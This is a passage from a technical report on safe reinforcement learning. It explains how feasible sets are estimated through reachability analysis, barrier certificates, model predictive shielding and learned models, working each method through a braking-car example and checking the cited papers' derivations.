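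In continuous time, the recursion becomes a partial differential equation, which gives Hamilton-Jacobi reachability its name. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, give a version for a finite horizon. For an infinite horizon and no disturbances, it reduces to

0 = max{h(x) − F(x), minᵤ ∇F(x)·f(x, u)}

Here f is the rate at which the state changes, and ∇F is the gradient of F. When F is above h, the equation requires that the best action keep F from rising. For the car, this action is full braking, and F = v²/20 − d solves the equation. At 10 m/s, this puts the boundary at the continuous-braking distance of 5.0 m.

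### Certificates written by hand

An engineer can also write down a formula and prove that every state it accepts is feasible. The proof relies on a control invariant set, in which every state has at least one action that keeps the system inside the set. If all the states in such a set satisfy the constraint, they are all feasible. The feasible set is the largest set of this kind, and a hand-written formula usually describes a smaller one. A valid formula makes no false-feasible errors, but it may reject many feasible states.

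A control barrier function B(x) is the most common type of certificate. It must be positive in every violating state, and in every state some available action must satisfy

B(x′) − B(x) ≤ −α(B(x))

where α is an increasing function with |α(z)| ≤ |z|. If α simply multiplies by a constant between 0 and 1, the condition becomes B(x′) ≤ (1 − α)B(x). A state with B ≤ 0 then always has an action that leads to another state with B ≤ 0.

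For the braking car, Yang and colleagues use B = −d + kv² with α = 0.1. A state satisfies the barrier condition if the distance d is at least kv², which is the distance the car needs to stop from speed v at a constant deceleration of 1/(2k). With k = 0.05, this deceleration is the full 10 m/s² of braking, and the required distance at 10 m/s is 5 m. With k = 0.5, the deceleration is only 1 m/s² and the required distance rises to 50 m, which is the overcautious case mentioned earlier. In their simulations, the model predictive controller with k = 0.5 braked immediately from states where the same controller with k = 0.05 coasted for a while.

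Even with k = 0.05, the barrier makes the car brake earlier than a reachability constraint that uses the same function, v²/20 − d, and has the same feasible set. The reachability constraint requires only that the function be at most zero at the next state, so at 10 m/s the car may coast until it is 5 m from the obstacle, starting its last coasting step at 6 m. The barrier also limits how much the function may rise in one step. At 10 m/s the function equals 5 − d, and a step of coasting raises it by 1. With α = 0.1, the barrier allows a rise of at most 0.1(d − 5), so the car must brake once it is less than 15 m from the obstacle.

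Setting α to 1 removes this difference, and setting it to 0.05 moves the start of braking to 25 m. Braking earlier restricts the policy more but leaves room for errors in the dynamics. Yang and colleagues observed the same difference in their simulations.

Their barrier with k = 0.05 is not quite valid for the stepwise car because it uses the continuous stopping distance. At 10 m/s, no available braking satisfies the barrier condition from 5.0 m to just under 5.5 m, and full braking satisfies it exactly at 5.5 m. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they chose α by trial and did not check that a suitable action always exists.

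The safety index, which Changliu Liu and Masayoshi Tomizuka proposed in 2014, is a similar certificate. Its basic form adds time derivatives of h until the action has a direct effect:

φ = h + k₁ḣ + k₂ḧ + …

For the car, this gives φ = −d + k₁v, which requires a distance proportional to speed. With k₁ = 0.55 s, the index demands 5.5 m at 10 m/s, which is exactly right, but only 11 m at 20 m/s, where the car needs 21 m. Limited brakes therefore call for a curved boundary. Yang and colleagues use

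φ = σ − dⁿ + kv

with σ = 0.12 and adjustable n and k. The index must satisfy φ(x′) ≤ max{φ(x) − η, 0}. If φ is positive, it must fall by at least η at each step. If it is negative, it may rise to zero at any rate, so the car can coast up to the boundary as it can under a reachability constraint.

With n = 0.5 and k = 0.23, the index requires 5.9 m at 10 m/s and 22.3 m at 20 m/s. The required distance is slightly longer than the exact one at every speed, so this index accepts no infeasible states. With n = 2 and k = 5, it requires 7.1 m at 10 m/s but only 10.0 m at 20 m/s, less than half the distance the car needs.

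An engineer can detect this error without computing the feasible set. To move along the boundary φ = 0 at speed v, the car needs a deceleration of

n v (σ + kv)^((n−1)/n) / k

At 10 m/s, the required deceleration is 9.0 m/s² for n = 0.5 and k = 0.23, which the brakes can deliver. For n = 2 and k = 5, it is 28 m/s², almost three times the brakes' maximum. Yang and colleagues found that a controller with the second pair of values accepted states that later left it with no solution.

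Barriers and safety indices take little computation to evaluate and can come with a proof. But as Yang and colleagues point out, neither provides a general way to find the largest feasible set, and tuning them towards it usually requires another tool, such as reachability analysis.

### Random dynamics

If the same action can lead to different next states, the designer has to decide how much risk a feasible state may carry. The strictest rule allows none. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, add a state to the bad set if every action has some chance of leading into it:

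Bₖ₊₁ = Bₖ ∪ {x : for every action u, at least one possible next state is in Bₖ}

An action is safe if none of its possible next states is bad. Checking this requires a list of the possible next states but not their probabilities. This rule matches the guarantee that Hans and colleagues require.

The strict rule can reject almost every state. Suppose the car's brakes have an independent 1 percent chance of failing at each step. However far away a moving car starts, it will hit the obstacle if the brakes fail enough times in a row. From 1 km away at 10 m/s, this takes 1,001 consecutive failures, but the probability is still above zero, so every moving car is infeasible. Xiong and colleagues avoid this by using episodes of fixed length. With 20 steps left, the rule requires a car moving at 10 m/s to be 20 m from the obstacle, the distance it would cover without brakes.

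Xiong and colleagues also study a learner that has to build the list of next states from experience. At first, their algorithm treats every action as safe. After each episode, it adds the observed transitions, reruns the recursion, and plans for the highest reward using only actions that still look safe. If a state appears to have no safe action, it ignores safety there and maximises reward. With high probability, the estimated bad set contains only states that really are bad, so the mistakes during learning are false-feasible errors.

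They measure safety by adding up, over all steps, how far each visited state exceeds the safety threshold. For S states, A actions, episodes of length H and T steps in total, this sum grows at most in proportion to

√(ST) + S²AH²

apart from logarithmic factors. The first term comes from noise in the learner's observations of each state's cost. The second comes from unexpected transitions. At most S²AH transitions can each surprise the learner once, and a surprise can spoil up to H steps. The average violation per step therefore tends to zero as T grows. If every unsafe state exceeds the threshold by at least a fixed gap C, the term S/C replaces √(ST), and the total stops growing with T except for logarithmic factors.

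Regret is the total reward the learner loses compared with the best safe policy. Xiong and colleagues' theorem bounds it by about √(H²SAT), while their abstract gives the looser √(H³SAT). They also prove that any algorithm with low regret on all problems must have a violation of order √(ST) on some of them, so no algorithm can improve on how the first term grows with S and T.

A less strict approach computes the smallest achievable probability of ever violating the constraint and accepts a state if this probability is at most a threshold δ. Ganai and colleagues give the recursion

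p(x) = max{c(x), minᵤ E[p(x′)]}

where E is the average over possible next states. In the example with failing brakes, p is about 9.6 percent at (5.5 m, 10 m/s), because a single failure during braking causes a collision. At 6.5 m the car can survive any single failure, and p is about 0.3 percent. With δ = 1 percent, the boundary at 10 m/s lies at exactly 6.5 m. If the risk recurs at every step forever, the threshold is useful only over a finite horizon, as in Eisele and colleagues' definition.

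The recursion for p uses c instead of h because averaging the reachability function can make an unsafe action look feasible. Suppose an action leads to a state with F = −1 90 percent of the time and to one with F = 5 the other 10 percent. The average F is −0.4, so the action looks feasible despite the 10 percent chance of a violation. Averaging p over the same next states gives 0.1, the correct probability of a violation.

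Hamilton-Jacobi reachability usually treats uncertainty as an opponent that picks the worst disturbance w within a known range:

F(x) = max{h(x), minᵤ max_w F(f(x, u, w))}

*Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) calls the resulting infeasible set a backward reachable tube. If the car's full braking can be anywhere between 8 and 10 m/s², the worst case is always 8 m/s², and the boundary at a speed of 10 m/s moves from 5.5 m to about 6.8 m. *HJ-Gauss* (2026) distinguishes this worst-case guarantee from a probabilistic one. The worst-case guarantee requires no probabilities but holds only while the disturbance stays within the assumed range.

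### The cost of exact computation

The car's boundary follows from a short formula, but most systems have no such formula. For those systems, a computer stores F at the points of a grid and interpolates between them, and the result depends on the grid spacing. For the car at 10 m/s, the recursion with linear interpolation finds the correct boundary of 5.5 m when the grid speeds are 1 m/s apart. With a spacing of 2 m/s it settles at 6.0 m, and with 5 m/s at 7.5 m. These errors are cautious because the stopping distance curves upwards with speed. In other systems, interpolation can make infeasible states look feasible.

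A finer grid reduces the error, but its size grows exponentially with the number of state variables. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) works through the numbers for 101 points per variable:

| State variables | Grid points |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10,201 |
| 4 | more than 10⁸ |
| 6 | more than 10¹² |

Storing one number for each point of the six-variable grid takes several terabytes. A seven-joint robot arm has 14 variables, a position and a speed for each joint, and would need about 10²⁸ points. The number of actions to check at each point can also grow exponentially with the number of joints. The car has 11 braking levels, so its whole grid needs about 112,000 checks per round, which is trivial. An arm with 11 levels for each of its seven joints would need about 19 million checks per round at every grid point.

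Grid methods are practical only up to about six variables. Ganai and colleagues report that designers have used them on systems with at most six, and *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) gives the same limit for standard hardware. Its own five-variable example uses a grid of 122 × 82 × 72 × 13 × 17 points, about 159 million in total, even though two of the variables get fewer than 20 points each.

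Within this limit, the computation has become much faster. Weekly and Bayen solved a three-variable pursuit problem in 9 milliseconds and a four-variable one in 16 milliseconds on a single workstation graphics processor, although *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) says that even small problems take seconds to minutes. At Weekly and Bayen's speeds, a robot could recompute its feasible set while it moves, for example when the wind changes. But their four-variable grid had only 31 points per variable, and *HJ-Gauss* notes that faster processors do not change the exponential growth in memory use.

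When limits on computation force a coarse grid, the result can be unreliable. *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2026) compares its planner with a grid-based controller for a six-variable vehicle model. Even with the coarser grid the researchers had to use, the computation took more than 115 hours and produced a 2.4-gigabyte table. The grid-based controller crashed before completing three laps of the track, which the researchers attribute to imprecise interpolation between the stored values.

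Some methods handle more variables by splitting a system into smaller subsystems or by assuming special structure such as linear dynamics. Without such structure, a larger system has no exact solution to use, even as a benchmark. In tests on a quadrotor with ten state variables, *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) left out five comparison methods because they needed exact values that could not be computed on a grid.

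## Estimating feasibility with a learned dynamics model

The exact methods work only if someone can write down the dynamics function f and the state has few variables. A learned dynamics model relaxes both conditions. The learner fits the model to recorded transitions (state, action, next state) and can then simulate dangerous manoeuvres without carrying them out. A simulation computes only the states along one path, so it also works for systems far too large for a grid.

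Every feasibility estimate made with a learned model depends on the model's accuracy. Simulating one backup policy requires accurate predictions along a single trajectory, whereas training a policy on simulated violations requires them in all the states that policy may visit. Other methods can tolerate model errors but need a reliable estimate of where those errors occur.

### Simulating a backup policy

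A backup policy, such as full braking, serves only to keep or restore safety. To test a state, the learner simulates the backup policy from that state until the system reaches a set of states already known to be feasible. For the car, this set can be all states in which it is standing still and has not passed the obstacle's edge. If the model is accurate and the simulated trajectory satisfies the constraint throughout, the tested state is feasible, because at least one policy, the backup policy, keeps the system safe from there.

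A failed simulation, like a real collision, shows only that the policy being tested fails. At 10 m/s, with a backup policy that brakes at only 5 m/s², the test rejects every distance below 10.5 m, even though distances from 5.5 m up are feasible. With full braking as the backup policy, the test finds the exact boundary, but few systems have such an obvious best backup policy. A stumbling robot, for example, may have to step forward, step back or crouch, depending on how it stumbled.

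The simulation must also run until it reaches the known set. A five-step simulation would classify the infeasible state (4 m, 10 m/s) as feasible, just as the five-step constraint did.

Model predictive shielding uses this test as a safety filter, a component that replaces a proposed action when it would lead out of the estimated feasible set. At each step:

1. The policy proposes an action, and the model predicts the next state.
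2. The filter simulates the backup policy from that predicted state.
3. If the simulation succeeds, the system carries out the proposed action. Otherwise it carries out the backup policy's action.

The fallback is safe because the backup policy already succeeded from the current state in the previous step's simulation. The first state must therefore pass the test too. If the car coasts from (8 m, 10 m/s), the filter allows it to reach 7 m and then 6 m. Coasting once more would lead to (5 m, 10 m/s), where the simulation fails, so the filter brakes fully and the car stops half a metre short of the obstacle. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Statistical Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani and Li, 2021) extends the test to random dynamics by sampling many simulations, which gives a guarantee that holds with high probability.

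The car in this example stops safely but brakes as hard as it can, which earns the worst reward. A backup policy ignores the task, so frequent interventions can stop the learner from making progress. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding* (2024) replaces the fixed backup action with a planner that searches for a safe action that also makes progress on the task. The planner uses the learned policy's value estimates for rewards beyond the end of the plan. At (6 m, 10 m/s), it could brake at 5 m/s² instead of 10. The bound on the reward lost through these recoveries shrinks exponentially as the planning horizon grows. In the experiments, the trained policies rarely triggered the shield and earned more reward than several competing methods.

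*Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification*, also from 2024, addresses errors in the model. It fits several models to data from a safe controller and corrects the learner's actions by planning with a margin around the predicted trajectory. This method produced significantly fewer constraint violations than comparable learning methods.

Thomas and colleagues object that planning at every step may be too slow for a robot that has to react in real time. They add that a planner that optimises reward only over a short horizon can do badly on tasks with long-term goals.

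### Penalising imagined violations

Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO) uses the learned model only during training, to simulate experience in which violations carry a penalty. The trained policy then acts without planning. The engineer has to specify which states are violations but not which states lead to them.

The method changes the task so that once the system enters a violating state, it stays there and receives a reward of −C at every step, for a discounted total of −C/(1 − γ). C must be large enough that the best policy never enters a safe-but-infeasible state, however much reward it could collect before the violation.

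The derivation compares the best possible outcome of an unsafe action with the worst possible outcome of a safe one. Let the task's rewards lie between r_min and r_max. An unsafe action leads to a violating or safe-but-infeasible state, so a violation follows within H* steps. At best, the learner receives r_max for H* steps and −C from then on:

[r_max(1 − γ^H*) − Cγ^H*] / (1 − γ)

A safe action leads to a feasible state. Even if the policy that keeps the system safe from there receives the lowest reward at every step, the total is r_min/(1 − γ). The safe action is always better if the first total is smaller than the second, which gives

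C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H* − r_max

The table shows the bound for γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1. The total reward without a violation is then at most 100.

| H* | C must exceed | Total penalty on entering a violating state |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.11 | 11 |
| 100 steps | 1.7 | 173 |
| 500 steps | 151 | 15,120 |

The bound grows exponentially with H* because discounting shrinks a distant penalty. The derivation is also off by one step. H* starts at the safe-but-infeasible state, but the action that leads there takes a step as well, so the exponent should be H* + 1. The three values of C then become 0.12, 1.8 and 153.

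For the braking car, rewards lie between −100 and 0. At speeds up to 10 m/s, H* is 10, and the corrected bound requires C to exceed about 112, although 11 would be enough. The bound is this high because it assumes that a safe policy might receive the worst reward forever, whereas full braking from 10 m/s ends after ten steps and loses only about 956 in discounted reward. With C = 5, however, the best policy can crash even when the car could stop. From (5.5 m, 10 m/s), coasting into the obstacle loses about 471, less than half as much as stopping.

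SMBPO applies the penalty in a training loop:

1. Collect some initial data with a random policy. After that, run one episode at a time with the current policy and store the transitions.
2. Refit an ensemble of neural networks to all the stored data. Each network predicts a mean and a variance for the next state. The networks differ because they start from different random values and see the data in a different order.
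3. Find the lowest and highest rewards in the data and recompute C.
4. Pick stored states at random and simulate H steps from each under the current policy. At each step, a randomly chosen network predicts the next state.
5. Update the value function and the policy on a mixture of 10 percent real and 90 percent simulated transitions. Any violating state has a value of −C/(1 − γ).

In this loop, the value function is the feasibility estimate. A state from which the policy always crashes gets a low value, so the policy learns to avoid actions that lead to it.

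Thomas and colleagues prove a safety guarantee for a more cautious version, in which the model outputs a set of possible next states. They call the model calibrated if this set always contains the true next state. The value of an action then assumes the worst member of the set:

Q(x, u) = r(x, u) + γ min over x′ in the set of maxᵤ′ Q(x′, u′)

With a calibrated model, Q is never higher than the true optimal value. If some action in a state has a Q of at least r_min/(1 − γ), the action with the highest Q leads to a feasible state. The test uses one-step predictions, which the equation links into longer chains. It cannot confirm feasibility in regions with little data, because the sets there must be large to contain the true next state, and the worst state in each set brings Q below the threshold.

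The code averages over the networks instead of using this worst case, which the researchers found too conservative and harmful to exploration. If one network in five predicts a collision, the average includes only a fifth of the penalty instead of all of it, and a large enough reward can outweigh that. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to the algorithm in the experiments.

Those experiments used four simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged cheetah, a four-legged ant and a humanoid. All earned reward for moving forward. The cheetah violated its constraint if its head touched the ground, and the others if they fell over. Thomas and colleagues compared SMBPO with four safe methods that learn without a dynamics model, and with the same algorithm without a penalty. They ran each algorithm five times per robot, using 10-step simulations for SMBPO.

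SMBPO earned similar or higher reward than the four model-free methods, with a fraction of their violations. These results appear only in plots, so the exact reduction is unavailable. Without the penalty, SMBPO learned about as fast but violated the constraints more often. In a separate test with fixed values of C, a larger C led to substantially fewer violations and slower learning.

The comparison with the model-free methods may overstate SMBPO's advantage. Those methods estimated future violations with discount factors of 0.5 or 0.6, which the researchers chose by tuning. With a factor of 0.6, a violation ten steps ahead gets only 0.6 percent weight, so these methods could barely detect a safe-but-infeasible state that far from its violation. The comparison with the unpenalised version is clearer evidence that the penalty helps, because both algorithms use the same kind of model.

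### The penalty under random dynamics

The bound on C assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues outline an extension to random dynamics but do not test it experimentally. They define the risk of an action as the probability of ever violating the constraint after taking it, if the learner then follows the policy that minimizes this probability. An action is "p-irrecoverable" if its risk is at least p. They then assume that, after any such action, the probability of a violation within H steps is at least q, whatever the learner does next.

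C must be large enough that every p-irrecoverable action is worth less than every action with a risk below p. For rewards between 0 and 1, the main condition is

C > (1 − qγ^H) / (qγ^H − p)

The derivation divides by qγ^H − p, so it requires qγ^H to be larger than p. But the appendix states that q can never be larger than p. If that is right, qγ^H is always smaller than p, because γ^H is less than 1. No positive C could then satisfy the inequality from which the condition comes, so the extension would never apply.

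The upper limit on q is the lowest risk of any p-irrecoverable action, because a violation within H steps cannot be more likely than a violation at any time. This limit can be higher than p, so the claim that q cannot exceed p is wrong in general. In a deterministic system, for example, every risk is either 0 or 1, so for any p between these values, a p-irrecoverable action makes a violation certain. If the violation always comes within H steps, q is 1.

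The extension therefore works only if no action has a risk between p and p/γ^H. With p = 10 percent and γ = 0.99, this gap must extend to 11.1 percent for H = 10 and to 27 percent for H = 100. For H = 500, p/γ^H is greater than 1, so no gap is wide enough. If every action has either a risk below 1 percent or at least a 50 percent chance of causing a violation within ten steps, the formula works and C must exceed about 1.2.

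Many continuous systems have no such gap. On a road with varying grip, the risk of a collision rises smoothly as the car gets closer to the obstacle before braking. Some action then has a risk of exactly p, so q is at most p and the proof gives no usable value of C. The penalty may still reduce violations, but it cannot enforce a risk threshold exactly. Because of discounting, an 11 percent risk of a violation 100 steps away incurs a smaller expected penalty than a 9 percent risk at the next step, however large C is.

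### How model errors move the boundary

A learned model's errors can accumulate because each prediction becomes the input for the next. Suppose the model assumes that full braking slows the car at 12 m/s², when the true value is 10. From 10 m/s, it predicts a speed of 8.8 m/s after one step instead of 9.0, and it predicts the distance exactly. After five steps, the predicted distance to the obstacle is 0.2 m too large, and by the time the car has stopped, the error is 0.82 m.

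At 10 m/s, the model therefore puts the boundary at 4.68 m instead of 5.5 m. From (5 m, 10 m/s), the simulated car stops 0.32 m before the obstacle, while the real car stops 0.5 m past the obstacle's edge. A backup simulation would classify this state as feasible, and in SMBPO's simulated data, full braking from there would avoid the penalty.

If the range of a learned model's error is known, the learner can plan for the worst case, as Hamilton-Jacobi reachability does. Suppose the data are consistent with a full-braking deceleration anywhere from 9 to 12 m/s². Planning for 9 m/s² moves the boundary to 6.06 m, which is 0.56 m too cautious but causes no false-feasible errors. Planning for the midpoint, 10.5 m/s², puts the boundary at 5.28 m, which is still too close.

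The learner can also reduce the uncertainty without taking a risk. Full braking from (7 m, 10 m/s) stops the car in time for every braking strength in the range. After one step of braking, the learner would observe that the speed had fallen to 9.0 m/s, which identifies the true braking strength and moves the boundary to 5.5 m.

### Treating unfamiliar states as failures

Complex robots usually have more unknowns than a single test can measure. Eisele and colleagues estimate the uncertainty of the learned dynamics model from how much an ensemble of seven networks disagrees, which tends to be little near the training data and more elsewhere. Their algorithm, Dyna-SAuR, sets a threshold for this uncertainty and counts exceeding it as a failure, like a fall or a collision. A state is acceptable only if some policy can, with high probability, keep the system safe and within the region where the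 model is reliable.

The algorithm learns a safety filter that uses a linear boundary in each state to separate allowed actions from forbidden ones. If the policy proposes a forbidden action, the filter replaces it with the nearest allowed one.

A separate filter policy places the dividing line by outputting a vector u of length at most 1. The direction of u determines which side is allowed, and its length ‖u‖ determines how much the filter forbids, from almost nothing near 0 to almost everything near 1. For example, suppose the car's braking is scaled so that −1 is coasting and 1 is full braking. If u points towards full braking, the filter allows all braking above 2‖u‖ − 1. From (6 m, 10 m/s), braking of 5 m/s² or more is safe. On this scale 5 m/s² is 0, so the ideal length is 0.5.

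Dyna-SAuR repeats four steps:

1. Fit the ensemble to all the data collected so far.
2. Train the filter policy entirely inside the model. It receives a reward of 1 for each step in the safe and reliable region and −100 for leaving it. A further term discourages long vectors u, so that the filter forbids no more than necessary.
3. Test the filter in the model, and continue training it until the average length of the test runs stops improving.
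4. Train the control policy, both in the model and in the real environment, with the filter correcting its actions. Add the new real data to the data set.

More data make the model reliable over a larger region, so the next filter can allow more.

The filter policy's learned value also estimates the time to failure. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Eisele and colleagues used, a value of 0 means that the expected time to failure is at least 69 steps. This bound holds for the exact value, which a neural network only approximates. The test in the third step has a similar weakness because it ends when the results stop improving, without checking that the failure probability is below any particular limit.

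Many of the simulations used to train the filter start 10 to 50 steps before an earlier simulated failure on one task, and 20 to 100 steps before one on the other. These ranges are guesses at the violation horizon H*. The aim is to start from states that are dangerous but still feasible, where the filter can learn to prevent the failure.

Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on two simulated tasks, with ten runs each. In the first, a cart had to balance a pole while moving to a goal at position 4.1 on a track that ended at 4.8. The algorithm failed at most once per run during training and achieved the highest reward of the safe methods.

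In the second task, a two-legged walker with 17 state variables and six motors had to move forward without tilting too far or leaving a permitted range of heights. The height limit creates safe-but-infeasible states, because once the robot has jumped too hard, nothing it does in the air can prevent a violation. The researchers report at least two orders of magnitude fewer failures than with the other methods, but give no exact count for this task. Their method earned about as much reward as PPO-Lagrangian. On both tasks, it earned less than a model-based method with no safety mechanism.

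These failure counts exclude failures during the collection of the initial data. Before safe learning could begin, the algorithm needed 30,000 steps of data for the cart and 4,000,000 for the walker, which a stabilising controller collected under random disturbances and without safety constraints. The walker's initial data equals 100 rounds of the algorithm, at 40,000 real steps per round. The comparison between methods is still reasonable, because the others also had the same amount of data or practice before the count began. But on a physical robot, the initial phase could cause most of the damage unless suitable recordings already existed.

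The researchers also checked the uncertainty estimate directly on the cart task by comparing predictions with the true dynamics on two grids of 81 × 81 states, with 32 actions in each state. For all five models they examined, every prediction in the region estimated to be reliable had an error below 0.01. The truly accurate region was considerably larger, so the estimate was cautious. The check covered only single steps on this simpler task, so it does not show whether the estimate is as good for the walker. On the walker task, the reliable region grew less and the reward stagnated, which the researchers see as a limitation of the method in systems with many variables.

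### How far safe exploration can expand the feasible set

A learner that never leaves its estimated feasible set can collect data only inside that set. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) examines how large the set can become under this restriction.

They start with an uncertain model, which gives a set of possible next states for each state and action. As in SMBPO's theory, this set must contain the true next state. A feasible zone is a collection of state-action pairs in which every state satisfies the constraint and every possible next state again has an action in the zone. The largest such zone follows from a worst-case version of the constraint decay function:

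G(x, u) = c(x) + (1 − c(x)) γ max over x′ in the set of minᵤ′ G(x′, u′)

As before, c(x) is 1 for a violating state and 0 otherwise. Repeatedly applying the equation leads to a unique solution, and the pairs with G = 0 form the largest feasible zone under the model.

A more precise model allows a larger zone, and a larger zone provides data for a more precise model. Yang and colleagues alternate between computing the largest zone and using data from inside it to rule out possible next states. They prove that the zone never shrinks and the model never becomes less precise. With finitely many states and actions, the process ends after finitely many rounds, when neither the zone nor the model can improve further. They call this point the equilibrium of safe exploration.

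For the zone to grow, the model must become more precise for some state-action pair outside it, where the learner has no data. This requires an assumption about how the dynamics vary between neighbouring states. Yang and colleagues assume that the distance between two next states is at most L times the distance between the state-action pairs that led to them, where L is a Lipschitz constant. The learner can then discard any possible next state that would break this rule given the available data.

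A smaller L gives tighter bounds from the same data. Suppose the learner has observed full braking slow the car from 2 to 1 m/s and uses this to predict the effect of full braking at 3 m/s from the same distance. The next speed can be at most 1 + L. For the stepwise car, the smallest valid L is about 1.05, which gives a speed of at most 2.05 m/s and braking of at least 9.5 m/s². With L = 1.5, the guaranteed braking falls to 5 m/s². With L = 2, the bound on the next speed is 3 m/s, so the observation no longer guarantees that the car slows down.

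The experiments show the same sensitivity. One task was a double integrator, a point that moves along a line under a limited force. It is much like the car but can accelerate in both directions. The task had 41 positions, 31 speeds and five actions. The initial model was exact near the resting state and uncertain elsewhere. With the correct L of 1.73, the zone grew to the true maximum in eight rounds without a violation. The table shows the results for larger values of L.

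| L | Rounds until the zone stopped growing | Share of the true maximum zone |
|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 8 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
| 2.50 | 1 | 0.84% |

Overestimating the constant by 16 percent stopped exploration almost immediately. An underestimate is more dangerous, because the learner may discard the true next state and class an infeasible state as feasible. Yang and colleagues recommend starting with a high value and lowering it until the zone grows to a useful size, but never below the true constant, which is usually unknown.

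The initial knowledge mattered just as much. Without a region around the resting state where the initial model was exact, the zone covered only 0.04 percent of the true maximum. Greater initial uncertainty elsewhere took more rounds to remove but did not change the final zone.

The equilibrium can also be smaller than the true feasible set. In a second task, with a pendulum, the zone stopped growing after 14 rounds, before reaching the true maximum. The data inside it may have been too limited to rule out the remaining dangers, or the algorithm may have missed next states it could have discarded. Finding every such state is computationally intractable in general, so Yang and colleagues use a faster test that finds only some. The running time of this test can still grow with the cube of the number of state-action pairs, which limits the method to small grids.

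### Choosing the length of the simulations

A simulation shorter than the violation horizon H* can miss the violation, as a short-horizon planner does, but a longer simulation gives model errors more time to grow. In the car example with 12 m/s² of assumed braking, the error in distance grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, and doubling the simulation from five to ten steps more than quadruples it.

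Thomas and colleagues tried SMBPO with simulations of 5 and 10 steps and found 10 slightly better. Ideally, the simulation length should exceed H*, but H* is usually unknown. This requirement is less strict for a method with a learned value function than for a planner. If a simulation ends in a state that already has a low value, that value reflects the later penalty, and repeated updates can carry it back over more steps than any one simulation contains. This works only if the data include the states in between and the learned values are accurate there.

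Dyna-SAuR instead varies the length of each simulation, stopping when the model's total uncertainty along it exceeds a second threshold. Eisele and colleagues do not count reaching this threshold as a failure, because it means only that further predictions would be unreliable. The method misses any later constraint violation that the value function does not already account for.

Short simulations suit systems in which trouble develops quickly, such as braking cars and falling robots. They fail when a violation comes long after its cause. Suppose a delivery robot has enough charge for 500 steps but is 510 steps away from the nearest charger. It will run out of power whatever it does, yet a 10-step simulation shows no violation. Dyna-SAuR's filter would have the same difficulty. With a discount factor of 0.99, a failure 500 steps away gives a value of 98.7, compared with 100 for a state that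 is safe forever, and an error in the learned value could easily hide the difference.

A larger penalty would also make the policy avoid harmless actions because of small errors in the model. For H* = 500 and rewards between 0 and 1, the total penalty is about 15,000. If the model wrongly predicts a 1 percent chance of a violation at the next step, the expected penalty is about 150, more than all the reward the robot could ever earn.

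For the robot, simulating the drive back to the charger is a better test. The drive takes 510 steps, but the model has to predict little more than the energy use per step. An error of 3 percent shifts the boundary by about 15 steps, which a modest reserve can cover. The designer can also rewrite the constraint so that h is the charge needed to return minus the charge remaining. The constraint then fails as soon as the robot can no longer get back, so a short simulation can detect the danger in time.

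## Learning a feasibility function from data

A learner can also estimate F directly from recorded transitions, without predicting next states. Each transition contains a state x, an action u, the constraint value h(x) and the next state x′. A neural network predicts F, and training adjusts it until its predictions for x and x′ satisfy a recursion. This avoids the errors of a learned dynamics model, but the estimate depends on the recursion and on which transitions were recorded.

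### The discounted reachability recursion

The exact method starts from F = h, but a neural network starts from arbitrary values, which the undiscounted recursion may never correct. Suppose the car is standing still 3 m from the obstacle. Its next state is the same state, so the recursion reduces to F = max{−3, F}, which any value of −3 or more satisfies. If the network initially outputs 2 for this harmless state, it will always classify the state as infeasible.

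Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, addressed this problem with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. In this report's sign convention, their recursion is

F(x) = (1−γ)h(x) + γ max{h(x), minᵤ F(x′)}

For the stationary car, the only solution is now F = −3. With γ = 0.99, each update removes 1 percent of the remaining error, so the first moves the estimate from 2 to 1.95.

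The same argument works for every state. If two estimates of F differ by at most 1 at every state, they differ by at most γ after one update, because taking a minimum or maximum cannot increase the difference and the factor γ shrinks it. This property is called contraction, and it means that repeated updates converge to the same solution from any starting point. Convergence is faster with a smaller γ. Reducing the initial error a hundredfold takes at most 44 updates with γ = 0.9, but up to 459 with γ = 0.99.

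### What the discount distorts

The discount can be interpreted as ending the run with probability 1−γ at every step. In the braking example, the car never moves away from the obstacle, so h never decreases along a trajectory. The discounted F is therefore the average value of h when the run ends. Runs that end before the collision have negative h, which lowers the average.

The true value at (4 m, 10 m/s) is 1.5. With γ = 0.99, the recursion gives about 1.28, which has the right sign. With γ = 0.9, it gives about −0.28, which wrongly classifies the state as feasible even though a collision is unavoidable. The table shows how far the boundary moves at two speeds.

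| γ | F at (4 m, 10 m/s) | Boundary at 10 m/s | Boundary at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| no discount | 1.50 | 5.50 m | 21.0 m |
| 0.999 | 1.48 | 5.48 m | 20.8 m |
| 0.99 | 1.28 | 5.28 m | 19.5 m |
| 0.9 | −0.28 | 3.72 m | 10.9 m |

The error is larger at 20 m/s because the collision is more steps away. The discounted solution always errs by underestimating the true F, because the recursion mixes h(x) into a maximum that is never smaller than h(x). Even a perfectly trained network therefore makes false-feasible errors near the boundary and no false-infeasible ones.

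A fixed safety margin does not solve this for all speeds, because with γ = 0.99 the car needs an extra 0.22 m at 10 m/s and 1.47 m at 20 m/s. A designer can instead raise γ towards 1 during training, which moves the solution towards the true F but slows error correction.

### Fitting the network

The recursion contains a minimum over actions, but a recorded transition shows the result of only one action. The usual solution is to learn a function G(x, u), the value of F if the system takes action u now and the best actions afterwards. For each recorded transition, the learner computes a target

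y = (1−γ)h(x) + γ max{h(x), minᵤ′ G(x′, u′)}

and adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between G(x, u) and y. The next state comes from the data, and the network itself supplies the values of the next actions.

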